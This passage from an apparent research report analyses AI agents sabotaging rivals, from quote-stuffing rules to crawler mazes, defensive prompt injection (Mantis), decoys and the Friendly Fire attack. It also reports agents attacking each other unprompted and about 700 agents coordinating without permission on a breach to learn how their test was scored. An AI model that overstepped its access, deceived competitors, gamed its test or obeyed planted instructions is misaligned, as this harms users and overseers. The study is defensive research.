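where *M* is the number of rapid cancellations in that minute, *m* is the average for the same minute over the previous 22 days, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number normally varies. If a stock averages 40 cancellations at 11:05 with a standard deviation of 20, it needs at least 640 to qualify. Gao and Mizrach also required at least 500 cancellations, and they excluded stocks that had been in a Reuters story on that day, the day before or the day after.

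Even with this strict definition, Gao and Mizrach found an average of 673 episodes a day in 2008 and 917 in 2011, the peak year, when a typical day's episodes affected 273 stocks and funds. A burst that included offers to both buy and sell counted twice. From 2013 to 2016, the average was roughly 200 a day, about 30% of the 2008 level. Gao and Mizrach connect the decline with a general fall in high-frequency trading, so it isn't good evidence that enforcement worked. Egginton and colleagues, who studied only 2010, found episodes on every trading day and in more than 74% of US-listed securities.

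Both teams found that trading became more expensive and prices less stable around a burst. Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after a burst with the same minute on the previous day, and the table gives their results. The spread is the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent.

| Measure | Day before | After a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on Nasdaq, median | 20.0 basis points | 23.4 |
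| Spread on Nasdaq, 90th percentile | 121.4 | 154.6 |
| Spread on the New York Stock Exchange, 90th percentile | 56.9 | 67.4 |
| Price range within the minute on Nasdaq, 90th percentile | 43.0 | 111.4 |
| Price range within the minute on the New York Stock Exchange, 90th percentile | 32.0 | 54.9 |

For a $20 share, the median spread on Nasdaq rose from 4 cents to about 4.7 cents. The added cost per share is small, but everyone who trades at that moment pays it, including people on exchanges where the burst didn't happen.

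Others kept trading during the bursts, and volume rose on every exchange, even in 98 episodes with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. This counts against the idea that a flood jams the whole market, but it fits the example above, in which the attacker needs the market to stay open while its rival falls behind. High-frequency firms gained a larger share of trading. In 2013, for example, their share at the 90th percentile rose from 33% to 61%.

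None of this shows that the bursts caused the changes. If a rumour or a large order moves a stock, algorithms will probably cancel more, trade more and widen their spreads at the same time. The number of cancellations also explained less than 11% of the variation in high-frequency volume in every year from 2008 to 2015 except 2013.

### Attack or by-product

A firm can have good reasons to cancel orders quickly. If it offers shares at $20.02 and a competitor offers them at $20.01, it has to replace its order or lose the sale. According to SEC figures that Gao and Mizrach cite, Nasdaq stocks averaged about 18 cancellations per trade in 2012, and exchange-traded funds averaged about 72. Egginton and colleagues describe how two algorithms can accidentally produce a burst by repeatedly responding to each other's latest quotes. Apple had more than a hundred bursts in Gao and Mizrach's data, but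 the news filter removed all of them.

The best evidence of congestion comes from Nasdaq, which sends stock data through six channels. It assigns stocks to channels by the alphabetical order of their ticker symbols, which has nothing to do with the companies' businesses. Gai, Yao and Ye found that message traffic for stocks on the same channel tended to rise and fall together, as one would expect if firms were flooding one stock to slow trading in others on its channel. *Know Thy Model*, by Zachary David, rejects this as evidence of quote stuffing and argues that routine software bugs can look malicious. Even if the pattern is real, it shows at most that stocks on a channel affect each other, which could happen without anyone planning it.

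The same dispute arose over the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points and soon recovered most of the loss. The data company Nanex blamed a deliberate attempt to overwhelm the market's systems, according to *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May*. Freedom to Tinker's *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the stock-market "flash crash?"* describes the theory more cautiously, as a denial-of-service attack that may have been inadvertent. *Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists* reports that Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's investigation, rejected the quote-stuffing explanation. The processor fell far behind that day, but heavy trading can also cause delays.

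Public data can't settle the question, partly because firms may place orders on Nasdaq anonymously. An outside researcher who sees 10,000 cancellations may not know whether they came from one firm or from two algorithms reacting to each other. It would help to ask, as with job queues earlier, whether the orders would still benefit the sender if they had no effect on anyone else's systems. A firm that replaces a quote to avoid being undercut would still benefit, but one that sends thousands of orders that could never trade would not. To apply this test, an investigator would need to know who sent the orders and what the program was designed to do.

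### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, addresses quote stuffing without using the name. Article 12 lists three ways in which placing, changing or cancelling orders can be market manipulation:

- disrupting or delaying the venue's trading system
- making genuine orders harder for others to identify, for example by overloading or destabilising the order book
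- creating a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price

The orders need only be likely to do one of these things. The article explicitly includes algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and can apply to the individuals who took part in a firm's decision as well as to the firm.

Besides causing delay, the orders must give a false signal about the market, push a price to an artificial level or affect a price through deception, or be likely to do so. A firm could argue that its 500 orders slowed a rival but misled nobody and didn't affect the price. A supervisor could reply that orders the firm never meant to trade on are themselves a false signal. The provision on orders doesn't mention intent, which helps the supervisor, but for some forms of manipulation a firm can defend itself by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. The regulation remains in force,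 though the European Union has amended it since 2014.

Separate rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, are meant to prevent floods before anyone has to prove manipulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second, to have enough capacity for twice the highest message rate of the past five years, and to be able to suspend a member and cancel its unfilled orders. A venue must publish its policy on these limits, known as throttles, but may keep the actual numbers secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below them.

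The venue must also monitor orders in real time and generate alerts within five seconds. Five seconds is a thousand times longer than the delay in the example, so an alert would come too late to save the rival's trade, though it can help investigators. A throttle can act in time only if it counts messages over short enough intervals. A limit of 1,000 orders a second would let through all 500 messages sent in a single millisecond.

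A further rule discourages firms from cancelling nearly everything they send. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) requires venues to calculate, for each member and each financial instrument,

(number of orders ÷ number of transactions) − 1

and a similar ratio based on volume, at least once per trading session. "Orders" here includes changes and cancellations. If a firm places 505 orders, cancels 500 and trades on five, the count is 1,005 and the ratio is 1,005/5 − 1 = 200. The venue compares this with its maximum.

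An attacker and a busy market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell, can both have a high ratio. Placing a two-sided quote counts as two orders and changing one counts as four, so a market maker that places one quote, changes it 250 times and trades five times has a ratio of 1,002/5 − 1, or about 199. An attacker can also lower its ratio by making more small trades. A venue needs to calculate the ratio only at the end of a session, so the rule is better at discouraging habitual flooding than at stopping a single burst.

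In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on areas where national supervisors had applied the rules differently, including controls on orders before they reach the market and the testing of algorithms (ESMA, 2026). It also discusses AI in trading. ESMA has separately proposed recasting the rules for trading venues, with a focus on trading halts, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025).

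### The US ban and the Trillium case

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing on futures markets, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is filled. Prosecutors have to show what the trader intended when placing the order, since it is legal to cancel after a change of mind. The futures regulator's 2013 guidance lists overloading a quotation system and delaying someone else's trades as examples of spoofing, so the ban can cover quote stuffing. For shares, regulators rely on more general rules against fraud and manipulation.

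One of the first penalties came in September 2010, a few months after the flash crash. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, fined Trillium Brokerage Services and nine of its traders $2.26 million. According to Egginton and colleagues, FINRA accused them of layering, which means entering multiple fake orders to create a false appearance of pressure to buy or sell and lure others into trades. Fining the traders as well as the firm makes it harder for a firm to treat fines as a business expense.

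The fine was over alleged deception rather than slowing rivals, although some newspapers presented it as a crackdown on quote stuffing. Deception is probably easier to prove. A trader who repeatedly places large bids, sells through a small order on the other side and then cancels the bids leaves a record of the trick and the profit. With quote stuffing, an investigator has to connect a burst of orders to a delay of a few milliseconds, and the delay to a trade that may have taken place on another exchange.

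### What an exchange has and the open internet lacks

These rules depend on all orders for a venue passing through one system, whose operator can slow a sender down or shut it out. The hospital group could do the same on its tender board, but nobody controls all the routes Alder's agent might use to reach Birch's, such as email, public web pages and outside tools.

Exchanges also know their members. EU venues must vet firms before admitting them and reassess them every year, and members must certify that they have tested their algorithms for the risk of disrupting the market. The venues don't have to check those tests, but a supervisor can act on a false certificate. If a member lets clients trade through its connection and they pass that access on to others, the member must be able to tell their orders apart. On the open internet, by contrast, Alder could open new accounts. A later section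 discusses proposals to close this gap by giving agents verifiable identities.

Supervisors also need records detailed enough to reconstruct an attack. *What do we know about high frequency trading* describes combined records of individual orders across markets as key to robust enforcement. One exchange's logs are not enough, because a burst of orders on Nasdaq can affect trading in New York. In a dispute between Alder and Birch, each supplier would hold its own agent's logs, and the hospital group would have only the messages on its board. Neither supplier would have much reason to hand over logs that showed its agent misbehaving, and no supervisor could routinely demand them.

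Even with all this in place, a limit borrowed from an exchange might not protect an agent that runs on a language model. Orders are short and have a standard form, so their number is a fair measure of the work they cause. Messages to an agent can be any length. In the earlier example, 18 long questions could exhaust Birch's agent, so a limit of 20 per supplier would not protect it. The hospital group would have to limit the length of the questions as well as their number, and base both limits on the work needed to read them.

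## Traps and counter-attacks against hostile agents

The owner of an ordinary website, unlike the operator of an exchange, has little power over the programs that visit it, so some owners try to make unwanted visits expensive for whoever runs those programs. They use methods that earlier sections described as attacks, such as endless useless pages and text that misleads the model reading it.

### Mazes and gates for crawlers

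AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but some copy the pages anyway. In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, received more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers, just under 1% of its total.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a trap for unauthorised crawlers. When Cloudflare's software suspects that a visitor is one, it adds hidden links to the page, which lead to a network of pages that a language model wrote in advance. The text is meant to be accurate but is unrelated to the site, so a crawler that follows the links wastes time and computing power. Cloudflare prefers this to blocking because a blocked crawler's operator notices and changes tactics. The trap also helps to identify crawlers, since people can't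 see the links and are unlikely to read four pages deep into irrelevant text.

Cloudflare needs few resources to serve stored pages, but the resources a visitor uses depend on what it does with them. A simple crawler only saves the text, whereas a language-model agent also uses tokens to read it. If a site mistook Birch's agent for a scraper while it was checking energy prices, the maze could use up tokens that the agent needed for the bid. Cloudflare shows the links only to suspected scrapers, but in its announcement it doesn't report how often it suspects the wrong visitor, how much crawlers wasted, or whether any left. It does acknowledge that older traps have become less effective because bots now look for hidden links.

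Anubis, a free program popular with open-source projects, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can open a site. For example, the browser might have to find, by trial and error, a number that produces a result starting with four zeros when combined with a given text and put through a scrambling function. If each character of the result can take 16 values, this needs 16^4 = 65,536 tries on average, while the site can check the answer with a single calculation. According to akyuu's *Website Uses Anubis Proof-of-Work System to Protect Against AI Scraping*, the work is meant to be negligible for one reader but to make mass scraping uneconomic.

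The second half of that claim is doubtful. If a puzzle takes one second of processor time, and an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, a crawler could solve a million puzzles for about $14. It may need to solve fewer, because Anubis admits visitors that have already solved one.

Archiveteam's *Anubis* better explains why the gate works. The most common AI scrapers can't run JavaScript, which the puzzle requires, so they fail however little computation the puzzle takes. But developers can add this ability. In August 2025, the code-hosting service Codeberg reported that crawlers seemed to have learned to solve the puzzle, in a post that Hacker News users discussed under moelf's *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. This is one site's observation, but it suggests that at least some crawlers adapt to the gate and keep scraping.

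Anubis also delays human readers while their browsers solve its puzzle, and it may shut out people who have switched off JavaScript. Archiveteam, whose volunteers preserve websites, warns that Anubis can block its crawlers too, because they behave much like the ones Anubis was built to stop.

### Instructions planted for an attacker

A defender can also exploit an attacking agent's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, built a system called Mantis that does this with prompt injection. On a real machine, Mantis sets up a decoy such as a file server that anyone can log in to or a web page with an obvious flaw. Once an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis inserts instructions into the decoy's reply, formatted so that a person at a screen wouldn't see them.

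Mantis responds only after a break-in, because an honest visitor has little reason to exploit a flaw. The researchers also found that agents were easier to redirect once they had made some progress. Instructions that seemed to help the agent finish its attack worked better than instructions to ignore its orders.

The instructions can aim to stall the attacker by sending its agent into a fake file system that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them. They can instead aim to give the defender control of the attacker's machine by getting the agent to run a command.

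Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three publicly available attacking agents. All three ran on GPT-4o, and two also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three training machines with flaws that were very easy to exploit. This made the test harder for Mantis, since an agent could break into the real system almost as quickly as into the decoy. The researchers ran each combination of agent, model, machine and defence ten times, with up to 30 rounds per run.

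Without Mantis, the agents captured the target file in 134 of 150 runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis achieved its own aim in 95.4%. Mantis usually failed when an agent bungled its attack on the decoy and moved on to a real service before reading the planted text. With the file-server decoy, counter-attacks worked in 148 of 150 runs and stalling worked in 143. Pasquini and colleagues explain that a counter-attack needs only one mistake from the agent, while stalling requires the agent to stay trapped.

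None of the trapped agents tried to turn back. The researchers could raise the attacker's bill by listing thousands of folders at each level, which would have made a human suspicious immediately. The bill was highest for an agent that put its recent results back into every prompt, lower for one that summarised them, and very low for one that cut off long inputs. The measures that would protect Birch from Alder's questions would therefore also protect an attacker from this trap.

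### Decoys against newer models

Those results come from 2024 models, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on the strongest models of 2026. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist planted instructions. It also cites a test in which an attacking agent identified decoys in 97% of cases when given specific advice on spotting them, and in 19% without it.

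Their own traps therefore contain no planted instructions. A fake service offers something valuable, such as login details, but the agent must first fill in a form or write a short report. Models write such reports in recognisably different ways. Using these differences and any model name the agent gave, the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. A defender can use this method to identify which model is attacking, but not who is running it, since thousands of customers may use the same model.

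Another defense that doesn't rely on planted instructions is to let the attack succeed against a copy of the target. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model study a web application and plan decoys for it, such as fake pages and passwords. Any visitor that used a decoy was marked as an attacker, and a fixed program then sent all of that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application containing a false secret.

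They tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and on ARTEX running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies began using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Decoys and isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tasks used to design the defence | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
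| ARTEX, same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only 31 of the 40 defended runs in the second row were valid, so the zero there is less certain. But the results on new tasks suggest the defence was not merely fitted to the old ones. Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX's attack worked on the copy while the real application stayed intact in about half of its runs against the decoys. In a quarter of all those tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine.

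Decoys are less effective when attackers can still reach the real weakness. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, a system that placed decoys beside it and reduced the share of successful attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Their own method depends on detecting the attacker early, because requests sent before detection reach the real application. It also treated each attacker as one identifiable visitor, so an attacker that changed its address would appear to be a new visitor with no history.

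A smaller study, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), casts doubt on how much decoys add to ordinary repairs. Ghifiardi set up a service that leaked a working key and had a small language model try to steal records with it. The theft succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 sessions once the leak was closed, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the leaked one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 sessions.

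This is compatible with the results for the isolated copy, because Ghifiardi knew about the leak and could close it, while Roh and colleagues were protecting applications against flaws that the defender had not been told about. When the defender knows about a flaw, fixing it is the better use of effort.

Ghifiardi also found that legitimate agents can fall for decoys, a problem that affects most traps. In one trial, an agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one when it came across it, and lost its access. Decoys rest on the assumption that honest users never touch them, but an agent that tries whatever looks useful might. This happened in a single trial with very small models, so the study doesn't show how common the mistake is. Ghifiardi's system blocked a visitor for only 15 minutes, which limits the damage from an error.

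### Friendly Fire

Some defenders use agents to inspect suspicious material, which gives attackers a way to reach those agents. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) presents one such attack, called Friendly Fire. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a harmful program to an outside software library, along with text that made the program look like a normal part of a security check. They then asked coding agents to check the library for security problems. The agents ran the program, which would have given an attacker a foothold on the user's machine.

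The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models, including Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools were in standard modes that let an agent run commands without the user's approval when another AI component considers them safe. Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models. In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed a mismatch in the files but ran the program anyway.

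The AI Now Institute says the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate. It contacted both developers, although their rules for reporting security flaws do not cover such attacks. Its account does not mention a reply from either.

The institute concludes that developers can't fix the problem within the model. It advises against letting any agent that reads untrusted material run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It also has little faith in human approval, because people who must approve every step stop paying attention. The demonstration supports the warning for the tools and modes tested. It is weaker evidence against running such agents in an isolated environment, because Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to break out of one.

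Friendly Fire is also relevant to defences like Mantis, because both hide the attack in material that seems to help with the agent's current task. Newer models were still vulnerable to this in 2026. Defensive injection may therefore still work against models that are better at resisting crude injections, but a defender would have to tailor the text more carefully.

### Whether to strike back

The case for counter-attack rests largely on speed and cost. Mantis is free, runs without human help and works whichever flaw the attacker is looking for. In the tests, it typically fooled agents within four to eight rounds. A human team would rarely react that fast, and some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access within hours. A successful counter-attack could also stop the agent from moving on to other victims and show who sent it.

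But a counter-attack may hit a machine that doesn't belong to the attacker. Criminals often work through computers they have hijacked, so the defender might damage another victim's system. A rival could also provoke this mistake deliberately. If Alder routed an attack through a third bidder's server, Birch's automatic response might force that bidder out of the tender and leave Birch with the blame. Pasquini and colleagues suggest using a captured machine to enter the rest of the attacker's network, which would increase the harm from a mistake.

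Retaliation can also start a conflict, as it did among the Claude agents that mistook colleagues for saboteurs. A counter-attack may achieve little against a careful attacker, who can run the hostile agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth seizing. If the defender sends its own agent to explore that machine, the defender's agent will have to read whatever the attacker has left there, which is the weakness Friendly Fire exploits.

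Breaking into someone else's computer is generally an offence, even in response to an attack (see the later section on law). *Say Shibboleth*, which has the same lead author as Mantis, now describes methods that take over the attacker's machine as "not generally applicable" because they can count as hacking back.

It matters where a trap takes effect. Fake passwords, useless pages and isolated copies all work on the defender's own system, and an attacker can leave at any time. A planted instruction also sits on the defender's system, but it may take effect on someone else's. In 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a free tool for testing software, hid an instruction in it that told AI coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. According to AI Now Institute, Claude Code caught the instruction but some other agents did not. The instruction put the work of jqwik's users at risk, although using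 an AI agent did not make them attackers.

Governments may let some firms go further. An article in Just Security argues that the US administration is probably open to private companies running AI cyber operations on its behalf, possibly with agents that work for long periods. Official authority wouldn't make it easier for a company to tell whose machine it was attacking.

Birch could protect its lowest price without touching anyone else's system. Suppose the true figure is $90,000, and Birch plants a file that lists it as $100,000. If Alder's agent steals the file, Alder might bid $99,000, and Birch could win with $97,000. The false file wouldn't harm a competitor that never took it. Birch would still have to keep the file away from its own agent, which might otherwise believe it and refuse to bid below $100,000.

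## When attacking a rival pays, and how the cases compare

Birch's false price file harms only a competitor that steals it. In most of the earlier cases the attacker acted first, but those cases differ in who wanted the attack, what the attacker could reach and what the target lost.

| Case | Origin of the attack | What the attacker could reach | What the target lost | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
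| Adversary against KataGo | Trained to win | The board, through legal moves, and the network's outputs | Games | Laboratory |
| Language models against other models | Told to attack | A conversation, or one text the target read | Its rules and secrets | Laboratory |
| Self-spreading images and messages | Designed by researchers | One agent, and others through it | Control of its output, working time | Laboratory, with weak attempts on Moltbook |
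| Altered tools, looping messages, endless requests | Designed by researchers | A tool's text, or an agent's messages | Tokens, time, storage | Laboratory, partly with live accounts |
| Claude agents on one server | Unprompted, after incompatible tasks | Programs and accounts, with administrator rights | Running programs, access, the task | Laboratory, with a similar conflict in Anthropic's internal use |
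| Manipulative sellers | Texts written by researchers | The seller's own listing, which buyers' agents read | Sales | Simulated market |
| Vending machine contests | Unprompted, in pursuit of a high balance | Emails to competitors | Profit, after trusting a false promise | Simulated market |
| Quote stuffing | Designed by trading firms, where it was deliberate | The exchange's message queue | Milliseconds, perhaps trades | Real markets |
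| Traps for crawlers and hacking agents | Designed by defenders | Whatever the visitor chose to read | Tokens, time, sometimes control of a machine | Real websites and laboratory |

Nearly all of these attacks came through input that the target, or the buyer's agent, had to read to do its job. KataGo had to read the board, and trading programs had to read the market feed. The main exception is the contested server, where the agents had administrator rights and could stop a rival's programs directly.

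The attacker was often weaker or simpler than its target. A novice could beat the Go adversary, and the tool that made agents waste tokens was an ordinary program that sent fixed messages. So buying a more capable model is not a reliable defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* also reports only a weak correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to planted instructions.

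Agents attacked their rivals unprompted in two of the cases, the contested server and the vending machine contests, and both were tests. On real exchanges and websites, people chose the aim and built the program to achieve it.

### Sabotage as an expense

Economists have long studied similar behaviour among employees, athletes and firms. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews this work and defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's performance. A saboteur expects to profit, whereas someone who punishes a rival may only want to enforce a norm. By this definition, a maze for crawlers isn't sabotage, because the site's owner and the crawler aren't competing for a prize. The Claude agents are harder to classify, since each wanted its own migration to succeed but also believed that it was responding to an attack.

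One of their examples closely resembles the sellers that manipulated buyers' agents. In the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen who didn't have to sell anything, only follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

In the basic model, a contestant can spend resources on its own work or on damaging a rival's. If *W* is the winner's prize, *L* the loser's, *p* the contestant's chance of winning and *c* its total costs, its expected payoff is

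L + p(W − L) − c

An attack is worthwhile if it raises *p*(*W* − *L*) by more than it adds to *c*. An attack that improves the chance of winning by five percentage points is worth 5 if the winner gets 100 more than the loser, but only 1 if the difference is 20. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used this reasoning to argue that smaller pay differences reduce harmful behaviour among workers paid by relative performance. There is some evidence from sport: according to Chowdhury and Gürtler, teams in Spanish football committed more fouls when a win began to earn three points instead of two. But a smaller difference also gives contestants less reason to work hard.

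The laundry tender has the largest possible gap, because one supplier gets the contract and the others get nothing. The hospital group could reduce the gap by splitting the work between the two best bidders, though it might then pay more.

Developers could create a similar incentive during training. Anderson describes a possible setup in which several agents share a task and the developer rewards each for its apparent contribution. He expects this to encourage agents to claim false credit and hide their work so that others can't steal it, though this is a forecast, not an experimental result. If Lazear's argument applies here, the agents might also learn to spoil each other's work.

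### Ten agents and one prize

The gain from attacking a rival depends as much on the number of rivals as on the prize. If ten agents each produce one unit of output and share a prize of 100 in proportion to output, each gets 10. If one agent then halves a rival's output, the total falls to 9.5 units and the attacker gets 100/9.5, or about 10.5.

The victim's share falls from 10 to about 5.3. The attacker gains only 0.53 of the 4.7 the victim loses, and the eight bystanders share the rest, though they put nothing into the attack. The attacker could have gained as much by raising its own output about 6%.

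Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because weakening one rival also helps all the others. With two agents of equal output, halving the rival's output would raise the attacker's share from 50% to 66.7%. With a hundred such agents, the same attack would raise it from 1% to 1.005%.

An agent that halves the output of all nine rivals leaves no bystanders. Total output falls to 5.5 units and the attacker gets 18.2, the same as it would get by doubling its own output. Each attack also adds more than the one before. The first adds 0.53 to the attacker's share and the ninth adds 1.52, because by then the attacker already produces a larger part of a smaller total.

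If each attack costs 0.7, attacking one rival loses money, but attacking all nine costs 6.3 and brings in 8.2. In a large field, an agent may therefore have good reason to attack either all its rivals or none.

If all ten agents attack each other equally, their shares return to 10, but they have spent resources on the attacks and the buyer gets less output. It may still be hard for one agent to stop. If the damage from separate attacks multiplies, an agent that stopped alone would have half the output of each of the others, and its share would fall to 5.3. But if a second attack on the same target does no further harm, as with a program that has already crashed, the agent would lose nothing by stopping and would save those resources.

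These figures depend on agents sharing the prize in proportion to output. In a tender with one winner, only the leading rival may matter. If Alder's bid is second to Birch's, making Birch's agent fail wins Alder the whole contract, however many weaker bidders there are, but if Alder's bid is third, the contract goes to the second-placed bidder instead. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that people in experiments and sports contests mostly target the strongest competitors, which can discourage strong contestants from showing their ability early or from entering at all. In a sealed tender, Alder might not know which rival to attack.

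There is also little direct evidence that sabotage declines as contests grow. One experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite found no effect of group size, but each act of sabotage harmed every opponent, so no bystander could benefit. The same would be true of an attack that works on many agents at once.

### Attacks that work on many rivals

An attacker saves most of the work of repeating an attack if the text that works on one agent also works on the others. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, using copies of six popular websites, including Amazon and Gmail. They planted persuasive text beside a button or link and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. They tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and text. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%.

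The texts that had beaten GPT-5 also beat the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had beaten DeepSeek-R1. In Security Arena, which used newer models and more varied goals, finished attacks worked on other models in 11.8% of trials.

The table applies these rates to the contest with ten agents. It assumes that the attacker sends the same text to all nine rivals, that each success halves that rival's output, and that the text works or fails on each rival independently.

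| Attack | Transfer rate | Attacker's expected share, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 10.0 |
| Security Arena attacks, reused on other models | 11.8% | 10.6 |
| Korgul and colleagues, texts that beat DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1% | 12.2 |
| Korgul and colleagues' texts that beat GPT-5 | 82.5% | 16.0 |
| An attack that never fails | 100% | 18.2 |

Writing to all nine rivals gains the attacker barely more than a guaranteed success against one rival at the lowest success rate, and about three quarters of the maximum possible gain at the highest. Whether mass sabotage is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has a text that works against a strong model.

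The contrast between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 partly reflects how many texts worked on each model. About 80 texts worked on GPT-5 and about 270 on DeepSeek-R1, so at most 30% of the texts that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5. The high rate for the texts that worked on GPT-5 is still informative, because they worked on the other models far more often than the average text did.

A click is also much less than half an agent's output, because it only takes the agent to a site that the attacker controls, where the attacker would still have to do the damage. But the planted text can help the attacker even if the agent doesn't click, since an agent that never finishes its bid loses the contract. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, agents that had seen the planted text reached their limit of 35 steps, which Korgul and colleagues interpret as agents going round in loops. Some of these agents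 might have got stuck anyway, since the weakest model completed only 22% of its tasks without an attack.

Sending everyone the same text also makes the attack less likely to succeed. Korgul and colleagues found that small references to the agent's task raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. Alder would lose most of this benefit unless it studied each competitor separately.

Competitions between human attackers also give mixed evidence on how well attacks transfer. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, most successful attacks were tailored to one model and one goal, but a minority worked widely with small changes. A single planted text caused violations in 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours on three Gemini models, and in 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models are now old. In the later competition on planted instructions, some strategies worked across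 21 of the 41 scenarios, but the organisers warn that contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the measured transfer.

Competitors that use the same model would probably be easier to attack together. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a risk. Suppose an attack in the contest has a 39.1% chance of working on all nine rivals and otherwise fails on all of them. The attacker's expected share is then 13.2, compared with 12.2 if the attack succeeds or fails on each rival independently, because each additional victim adds more to the attacker's share than the one before. Differences in the rivals' instructions and harnesses would weaken this effect.

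Resource denial may be easier to use against many rivals than a jailbreak, because it doesn't depend on finding words that defeat a particular model's training. The altered tool worked on all six models in its test, although its designers had first refined the wording. Alder used 9,000 tokens to send its 18 long questions. Sending them to nine suppliers that had Birch's budget and also kept every message would take 81,000 tokens, less than a third of what one agent needs to prepare its bid.

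### Retaliation and repeated dealings

Besides paying for tokens, an attacker may have to hide what it did, and it risks punishment and revenge. Suppose a supplier that attacks the other nine keeps its gain of 8.2 but, if caught, misses the next three contests, each worth 10. Since it risks losing 30, the attack is worthwhile, before other costs, only if the chance of being caught is below 27%. If the supplier attacks just one rival, it gains 0.53, and the chance would have to be below 1.8%.

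But a mass attack gives more people a chance to notice it. If each of nine rivals has an independent 5% chance of identifying the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 37% (1 − 0.95^9). With these figures, neither attack pays. A supplier that never expects to bid again has no future contracts to lose, so the same calculation wouldn't deter it.

Laboratory experiments with people suggest that the threat of revenge discourages sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this works only if victims know who attacked them and meet the attacker again. Attacks by agents often meet neither condition. A slow reply or a misleading web page may look like an ordinary fault, and whoever runs an agent can start a new one under another name. Anthropic writes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose". That is less true of the people or firms they act for. Alder the company can't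 change its name before every tender, so the threat of exclusion can still deter it if investigators can connect the agent to the firm.

Revenge can also make matters worse, as it did in the conflict among the Claude agents. In another experiment in the same survey, players could retaliate against retaliation, and the attacks could escalate until everyone did badly.

### Hundreds of agents working together

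The contest model assumes that agents are self-interested, so each would rather leave an attack to others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suggests that this may not always hold. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale, but they attacked a company rather than a rival agent, and did so to find out how their test was scored.

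### Whether it has happened

As of September 2026, nobody appears to have documented a deployed AI agent attacking a competitor's agent at scale for gain. Anderson's August review of prominent incidents involving several agents covers the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt by Claude agents to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a hacking group's use of Claude for espionage. None of these attacks targeted a competitor's agent.

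Trading provides the closest example of AI agents attacking rivals. The fake orders in the Trillium case may well have fooled rival trading programs, but such programs are borderline agents, and people chose the scheme. The evidence of deliberate quote stuffing is even weaker.

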